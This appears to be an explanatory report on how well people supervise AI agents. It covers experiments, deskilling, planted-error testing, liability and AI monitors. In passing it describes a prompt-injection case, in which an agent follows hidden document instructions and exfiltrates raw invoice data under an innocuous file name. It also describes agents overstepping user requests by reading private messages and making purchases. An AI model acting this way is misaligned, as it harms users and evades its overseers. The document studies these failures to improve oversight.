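The results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On average, letting the better one decide everything would have been more accurate.

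The average hides an important difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
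| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

If this holds for agents, supervision becomes less useful for accuracy as the agent becomes better at the task than its supervisor. But the pooled results mostly measure average performance, which treats every error alike. A supervisor who wrongly blocks ten refunds and prevents one wrongful disconnection lowers accuracy, but may still be worth having if the disconnection would have done more harm. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular workplace.

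*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback.

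When the AI explained its output and people also got feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies might explain these results. The criticism is still a good one, but many real supervisors lack feedback too. For example, a recruiter rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

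### Supervising an agent over many steps

A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the same image again, but someone checking an agent's work may need evidence from many steps earlier. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) adds that an agent that doesn't pause between steps gives its user fewer chances to intervene before its actions take effect. Experiments with agents are therefore more relevant than the mammography study, even though they are newer and mostly smaller.

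*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* includes an experiment on errors of this kind. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a document containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

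Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests to approve an agent's action, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps reduced it to 33%. The rate fell to 24% when the same information was organised around the combined effect of the steps, though this last improvement could be due to chance.

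The better results came with slower decisions and more wrong refusals. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 to 39 seconds with the two fullest displays. Approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%. Even the best display did not help people catch violations that depended on how several steps were connected. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest displays.

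The experiment on users' own rules mentioned earlier, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), studied 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

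Participants who decided on every action took an average of about eight seconds per decision. They blocked about 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the actions that the tasks required. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven cases of overreach, and users approved 46% of them. Better detection by the model could not have improved this result, because it had already referred every case.

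Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. When participants decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The participants also had no real money or privacy at stake, and they might take longer than eight seconds to decide if their own bank accounts were involved.

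*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how supervision fails. In this experiment, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

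Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Most did check the agent's work, as the researchers found by tracing what happened in each case:

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
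| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two faults in a different way. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the bill should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a fault but did not understand what it meant.

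They also judged their own performance poorly, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault. Programming skill seemed to help, since the six beginners fixed 17% of the faults and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Experienced developers outside the laboratory can be overconfident too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, some of whom treated test results as guarantees of correct code.

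Participants' attention appeared to fade quickly after they saw the agent fail. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

People have similar problems supervising agents that browse the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants could watch and steer an agent while it calculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, but 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the last, participants judged finished work, half of it wrong. They were right 73% of the time with an ordinary display and 77%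 with the improved one described earlier. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the improved display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Across the studies, participants often defended a wrong answer by pointing out that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

All these experiments contained far more errors than ordinary work would. Half of the permission requests were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day. Anthropic's testers, who each faced only one planted command, refused it 13.6% of the time. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that rarity caused the lower refusal rate, but people probably search less carefully when they seldom find anything. So although people in an experiment caught half of an agent's errors, a company's staff may catch fewer.

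### Where supervision helped

Supervision improved results in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on dark patterns, website designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Twenty-two people completed eight of 16 online tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the work and could stop it when they disagreed.

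People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. On one website, a box to share the user's data was ticked by default. This manipulation was avoided by 33% of people working alone and 80% of those supervising.

Some of this success was due to the agent. When the researchers tested it without these supervisors, it avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks are the best test of what people added. On average, people avoided the manipulation in about 54% of cases in these tasks when supervising the agent, compared with 33% when working alone.

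The supervisors succeeded mostly by being cautious. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, even if they hadn't recognised the trick. This worked because they lost nothing by stopping and each person watched only one agent. In an office, someone who stopped the agent this often would soon have a large backlog. The supervisors also noticed manipulation less often, reporting none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone, partly because they looked only at the items the agent had chosen.

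This result and the other good ones suggest that people supervise best when they know the work well or get a clear sign that something is wrong, but supervisors of agents often have neither. The bird experts in the meta-analysis and the very experienced readers of brain scans could judge the case without relying on the machine. In the coding experiment, participants readily noticed a fault when it made the automatic checks fail. They also fixed more of the hidden faults in the second half of the session (51%) than in the first (28%), after learning how their earlier solutions had done.

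### What reviewers catch in a day

Supervision can look more effective than it is when judged by the share of errors that reviewers catch in their own queue. The electricity supplier's reviewers, for example, see 2,000 of its agent's 40,000 daily actions. Suppose 40 of these are wrong, as are 190 of the other 38,000. The sorting works fairly well, since errors are four times as common in the queue as outside it, but most errors still never reach a reviewer.

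Suppose also that reviewers catch half of the errors they review and wrongly reject 3% of the sound actions. They then catch 20 errors and reject about 59 of the 1,960 sound actions, so about three-quarters of their rejections are mistakes. The supplier can truthfully report that its reviewers catch half of the errors they review, but they catch only 20 of the day's 230 errors, or about 9%.

Even perfect reviewers would catch only 40 of the 230 errors, or 17%, because the rest never reach them. If better sorting put 120 of them in the review queue, the original reviewers would catch 60 without becoming any more careful.

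The experiments give some idea of how much these results depend on the reviewers. The table applies their rates to the same 2,000 actions.

| Source of the rates | Errors caught, out of 40 | Sound actions rejected, out of 1,960 | Share of all 230 errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 20 | 59 | 9% |
| Yan, approving every action | 24 | 116 | 10% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, short prompt | 18 | 163 | 8% |
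| The same experiment, best display | 30 | 278 | 13% |

The best display catches the most errors, but it also leads reviewers to wrongly reject nine requests for every error they catch. The ratio is this high because 98% of the queue is sound. In the experiment, half of the requests were unsafe, so rejecting 14% of the harmless ones seemed a modest drawback. Real reviewers would probably adapt by rejecting fewer requests, and would then miss more errors too. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's test, they would catch about five of the 40.

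Whether the review is worthwhile depends on which errors it catches. In the invented example, the supplier spends 100 hours a day on review, or five hours for each error caught. If staff cost €20 an hour, each caught error costs €100, not counting the harm to customers whose valid refunds were rejected. That is worth spending to prevent a wrongful disconnection that costs €5,000, but not a wrong refund that costs €50.

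### Loss of skill

Supervisors who can catch an agent's errors when it is first deployed may become less able to do so over time. This is part of what Bainbridge called an irony of automation. The clearest recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas (growths in the bowel that can become cancerous) and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared how 19 doctors performed *without* AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. Across 1,443 procedures, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval for the decline of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline was still associated with AI use after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

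If the doctors had lost skill, the loss was large compared with what the AI adds. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a study of about 17,600 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of procedures with AI and 27.3% without it, with no significant difference for advanced adenomas. The two studies involved different doctors and patients, so subtracting the gain from the loss would prove little. But a clinic whose AI system fails for a week could plausibly do worse that week than if it had never bought one.

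But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes at the clinics could have lowered the detection rate. Doctors might also have kept their skill but paid less attention when they knew the AI was off. An editorial on a different study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a Norwegian trial, says there is still little evidence on whether doctors improve or lose skill over time.

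People who supervise agents may be at greater risk of losing their skills than doctors who use AI. The doctor still moves the camera and examines the bowel, but a clerk who approves an agent's refunds no longer works any out. If programming skill helped people find hidden faults in the coding experiment, losing that skill should make them worse supervisors. No long-term study has tested this with agents, and the clerk might learn something from seeing thousands of cases.

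### Why there is little evidence from real workplaces

To measure how many errors its supervisors miss, a company would need a second team to review a large sample of approved actions without knowing what the supervisors had decided. This is expensive, and the results may embarrass the company. The EU AI Act does not require such a review, and companies that have relevant figures often keep them private, as the driverless-vehicle companies did when Senator Markey asked about their remote assistants.

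Measuring the effect of supervision also requires a comparison with unsupervised work. Researchers could randomly choose some cases to go ahead without review, but that is hard to justify for loan refusals or prescriptions, and often illegal. Without random selection, comparing reviewed and unreviewed cases is unreliable because companies send the difficult ones to people. The Michigan fraud accusations had this problem.

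Medicine has better evidence partly because hospitals already count outcomes. A clinic can calculate each doctor's adenoma detection rate before and after it introduces AI. Most office work has no equivalent measure. An employer doesn't learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so it can't tell whether a recruiter who overruled the agent was right.

Agents are also hard to study because they keep changing. Suppose a supplier spends six months measuring how well its reviewers catch errors, then replaces the agent's model. The new model may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to recognise, so the supplier would have to measure again. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that research on overseeing agents is still largely conceptual, and that much less is known about what users actually do.

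## What makes supervision work better, and what could stand in for it?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions for effective supervision from the assumption that its main purpose is to reduce risk. The supervisor needs the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to use that power well, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly.

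### Ten seconds and no sources

Suppose a national welfare agency uses an AI agent to check whether people still qualify for housing benefit. The agent reads their letters and tax records and proposes to stop some payments. For each proposal, an official sees the person's name, a one-sentence reason such as "adult son now lives at the address", and buttons to approve or reject. She has ten seconds per case, so she decides 2,160 cases in six hours.

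She appears to have the power to change the outcome, because the payment continues if she rejects the stop. But Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. Her reject button would be a pseudo-option if the agent proposed the same stop every day until a colleague approved it. Rejecting the stop would also do little good if the agent had already told the landlord. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action.

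She clearly lacks the knowledge she needs, because the sentence on her screen would look the same if the agent had mistaken the son's postal address for his home. More time would not help unless she also had something else to examine, such as the son's letter, and the letter would not help much if she still had only ten seconds.

Having to decide quickly doesn't necessarily mean she lacks self-control. Sterz and colleagues say a worker has self-control even when making a split-second decision to hit the stop button just before a robot injures someone. They think self-control fails when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and a job with 2,160 similar cases a day is probably that dull.

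An official's good intentions may conflict with a daily target. Requiring her to explain herself could make this worse, because if she has to write a report only when she overrides the agent, she has a reason to accept its decision in doubtful cases. The agency could instead ask for reasons in a random selection of cases, whether or not she overrode the agent.

Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. If so, the official is not an effective supervisor and does not deserve blame for an error she could not have seen. People may sense this themselves. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those with such a choice.

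The four conditions help the agency rule out useless remedies, such as sending this official on a course about automation bias without letting her open the file. They don't specify how many seconds are enough, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that to the context.

### Planted errors

Airports regularly test whether security staff are paying attention. Weapons in luggage are very rare, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test if they detect too few of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

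Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one of their four experiments, students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 74.4% of the real targets with planted targets and 68.7% without. Most of the gain was for the letter that the researchers planted more often, where the share found rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The gain for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could be due to chance.

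An agency that plants wrong amounts may therefore make its officials better at spotting wrong amounts but not confused addresses. It should plant copies of the agent's own past mistakes and keep adding new ones. The method also takes time. In the first experiment, the researchers added 50 planted screens to 250 ordinary ones, so one screen in six was a test.

Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from their airport. About a third of such images looked flawed or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners there detected 88% of the planted items, which could overstate the share of real weapons they would find. But Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection at airports using the system than at others, though the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways.

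For the welfare agency, planting errors may be more useful for measuring how many errors its officials catch than for making them more attentive. If it plants 100 errors in a month and its officials catch 60, their true detection rate for that type of error is probably between 50% and 70%. Few employers have even that rough an estimate. For one official who catches 12 out of 20, the range is about 36% to 81%, which is too wide to justify disciplining her.

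### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A person who sees the machine's answer first tends to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that having people record their own view beforehand partly counters this effect, although people like such systems less. Becker and colleagues report that simply forcing a delay did not stop people from missing rare targets.

If the official decided every case from scratch, the agent would save little work. The agency could instead show her the son's letter and ask her where he lives before revealing what the agent concluded. That might take a minute, and it leaves a record of what she thought. It helps only if somebody has picked the right question, because a question about where the son lives would still let her miss an error in the tax records.

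Longer explanations from the system are a doubtful alternative, since some studies have found that they increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. In the permission experiment, the displays that helped people catch unsafe requests showed what the agent had done rather than why its decision was good. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that supervisors need help to recognise when the evidence in front of them can't support a conclusion. For example, the screen could show the official that the proposed stop is based on a single undated letter.

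### A second reader

If one reader catches half of the errors, two who work independently should catch 75%. But if both are misled by the same things, the second adds nothing. Two officials who read the same wrong sentence are much closer to being misled together than to working independently. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence from visual searches as inconclusive, since one study found that adding a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another found that it did not.

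The second official should therefore work from the documents without knowing what the first one decided. Even then, besides the cost of the salary, a second official can increase the number of stops wrongly blocked. If either official can block a stop, and each wrongly blocks 3% of sound stops, together they may block nearly 6%.

The AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches. The legal scholar Johann Laux suggests adding a third, arguing that two people are nearly always too few to benefit from pooling their judgments. That is a good objection to averaging two opinions, but it is weaker when each person has a veto, because the second person then needs to notice only what the first one missed.

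### Workload, breaks and practice

Giving the official three minutes per case instead of ten seconds would cut her daily total from 2,160 to 120. The agency would need 18 times as many officials, or would have to send its current officials only one case in 18. Ordinary software could take over checks that need no judgment, such as whether the name on a letter matches the name on the claim.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. These measures don't depend on a supervisor noticing that her attention is fading. The recommendations draw on research into fatigue and automation, but Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how many more of an agent's errors people would catch.

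The content of the job matters as well as its length. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to research on work design and suggests that supervisors are more likely to have good intentions when their work is motivating and satisfying. The official would probably pay more attention if she investigated twenty doubtful claims and learned how each turned out.

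Mitchell and colleagues want supervisors to keep doing the underlying task without AI so they don't lose the skill. This is sensible given the colonoscopy results, but nobody has yet shown that such practice preserves the ability to supervise agents. If officials decided one claim in twenty without seeing the agent's proposal, the agency could also compare the two answers and learn where the agent goes wrong.

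Training has had mixed results. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who practised on a system's actual errors became better at spotting them. Other research has found that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

### Proposals made for agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more people rely on agents, the less able they become to supervise them, a position they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer." They propose many supports, some adapted to agents' long chains of actions. The weaknesses in the table are possible problems, not findings.

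| Proposal | What it might mean for the official | Possible weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review related actions as a batch | She sees every change to one family's benefits together | One click may approve a mistake along with nine sound changes |
| Ask a question at high-stakes moments | She states what her approval assumes | She may give the same answer every time |
| Offer a choice of actions | She can stop the payment, continue it or request a document | Every option may rest on the same misreading |
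| Track whether she looks for evidence | The agency sees if she opens more files when more money is at stake | She may open files without reading them |
| Check the agent's summary against its log | An auditor finds steps that the summary left out | The log must be complete |
| Separate her role from the benefits of approval | Her pay does not depend on money saved | Her manager's pay might |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance and that supervisors may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the work.

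They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train the next version on it. If tired officials approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way. Nobody knows how often this happens, but developers can guard against it by training only on audited approvals.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas people using an agent must authorise its actions while it is working through a plan. That difference is real, but people may still be able to learn the new task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites several studies in which people and agents together outperformed agents alone. However, helping an agent with one's own task is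 easier than approving proposals about strangers all day.

### Green's case against relying on supervisors

The supports described so far are based on the assumption that better conditions can make human supervision work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues in four steps that governments should stop making this assumption.

1. **Governments rely on people to make algorithms safe.** Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. They restrict solely automated decisions, leave the final decision to staff, or call for "meaningful" human involvement.
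2. **People cannot do this reliably.** They follow bad advice and often override good advice. American judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk score recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.
3. **The duty therefore makes flawed systems look acceptable.** In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score that may not change any sentence is useless, while one that may change sentences still raises the court's worries about error and bias.
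4. **Agencies should have to prove their case first.** An agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that staff can supervise it and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

Under this proposal, the welfare agency would have to test its officials on a few hundred old claims with known mistakes before using the agent on new claims. With ten seconds and no documents, the officials would presumably fail, and the agency would have to redesign the job or abandon the agent.

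The second step is too strong as a claim about all supervision. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and software may well make these better than the people who check it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved results on average when they were better than the AI at the task. An official with the right letter in front of her may be much better than an agent at working out which address is the son's home. Green accepts that better design could improve supervision, and says that how much it could do so is an open empirical question.

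Green supports the third step with cases that show why agencies find it attractive to promise human review. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green does not measure how many agencies would have rejected a system if they could not have promised human review.

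Requiring proof may also be unfair to new systems, because unaided officials make serious mistakes too, and nobody has to run an experiment before letting them continue. If an agent and its supervisors would make half as many mistakes as the current staff, a slow approval process harms claimants. Green's test is whether decisions improve. That is the right comparison, but it requires the agency to measure how well its staff perform now.

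Even so, the fourth step requires only that people fail often enough for an agency to need evidence, and the experiments on agents support that.

### Designing for supervisors who fail

Laux accepts much of Green's criticism but draws a lesson from democracy. Voters don't have to trust politicians, because elections, courts and the separation of powers limit the damage that unwise or dishonest ones can do. Laux wants institutions to treat AI supervisors with the same distrust, since they may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives.

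At the welfare agency, a separate team could recheck some approvals, outside auditors could rotate to keep them from becoming too friendly with the agency, and claimants could appeal to someone with no stake in the original decision. The agency would also have to publish its reasons for using the agent. These safeguards can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years is less likely to come under the agency's influence but may have only just learned how the system works.

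Laux supports Green's experiments where there is a workable standard of success, but warns that experiments can create false certainty where people disagree about what a good outcome is. Researchers can count the payments the agent wrongly stopped, but they can't settle by experiment whether it is fair to investigate single parents more often because their circumstances change more often.

Distrust is a sensible starting point because it does not depend on unusually attentive officials. But the extra checks work only if they fail in different ways. An appeals officer who reads the same one-sentence summary as the first official will probably repeat the mistake, and each added check gives earlier reviewers a reason to assume that someone else will look.

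### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) shows how people blame the person nearest to an accident even when others had more control. At Three Mile Island, filters had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes, but the headline left out the people whose decisions had made those mistakes likely.

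Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

Whether the law produces moral crumple zones depends on the type of liability. The organisation is usually liable for claims for money. In many legal systems, an employer must compensate people whom its staff negligently harm at work, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake even though no employee was involved. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective product remains liable to the injured person even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The AI Act's fines for poor supervision apply to providers and deployers,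 not to the employees they assign to supervise.

Criminal law and professional discipline are more likely to hold the individual responsible. After the crash in Tempe, Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family, but only the safety driver was convicted. An American doctor who signs an agent's faulty prescription can be sued personally and may lose her licence. An ordinary official probably faces neither, but she can lose her job, and her name on the approval makes her easy to blame.

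Some laws move responsibility away from the nearest person. Britain's Senior Managers Regime places it higher up in financial firms. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the driver's seat will generally not be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself. The EU's AI Act places less responsibility on the people who set the workload. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

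Green would still hold supervisors accountable, but would also consider whether the agency should have used the system at all and whether anyone could reasonably have supervised it. That seems fair and is close to the four conditions. An official who ignored a clear warning with the file open in front of her deserves some blame. If she had only ten seconds and no file, the person who designed her job deserves much more of the blame than she does.

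### What could replace the supervisor

An agency that doubts its supervisors can test the agent more thoroughly before release. If it runs the agent on 5,000 old claims with known answers, it will find the common mistakes without harming anyone. But as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. A new tax form, for example, could cause an error that none of the old claims revealed. They also point out that testing long tasks costs much more than testing single answers.

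Limits on what the agent may do don't depend on anyone's attention. The agency could bar the agent from stopping any payment until the claimant has had 21 days to respond, or from cutting a benefit by more than a tenth. These rules contain the harm from mistakes nobody foresaw. They don't help establish whether the son has moved in, though, and a tight limit also delays correct decisions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, much as Utah's prescribing pilots do in stages. The agency would have to make sure that the good record reflected the agent's own work and not officials' corrections. It should also restore the stricter limits after a major change to the model.

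Audits of outcomes can show whether the whole arrangement works. If trained staff reinvestigate 300 randomly chosen stops each month and find nine mistakes, the true error rate is probably between 1.4% and 5.6%. The agency would soon notice if the rate rose to 10%. Appeals alone can't provide this figure, because many people never appeal. But an audit comes too late for a family that has already lost its home.

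AI monitors come closest to replacing the person who checks each action. They can read every step and don't get bored. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than its human testers did. An AI monitor could read the son's letter in all 2,160 cases, though it might misread it the same way the agent did.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests the most capable models, known as frontier models, before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

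The agency could depend less on the monitor by planting errors to test it as well, and by having officials investigate a random sample of the cases it passed. Officials would then examine perhaps a hundred files a day with the documents open, instead of reading 2,160 sentences. They should be able to tell from their sample if the monitor got worse, provided they had not seen its verdict first.
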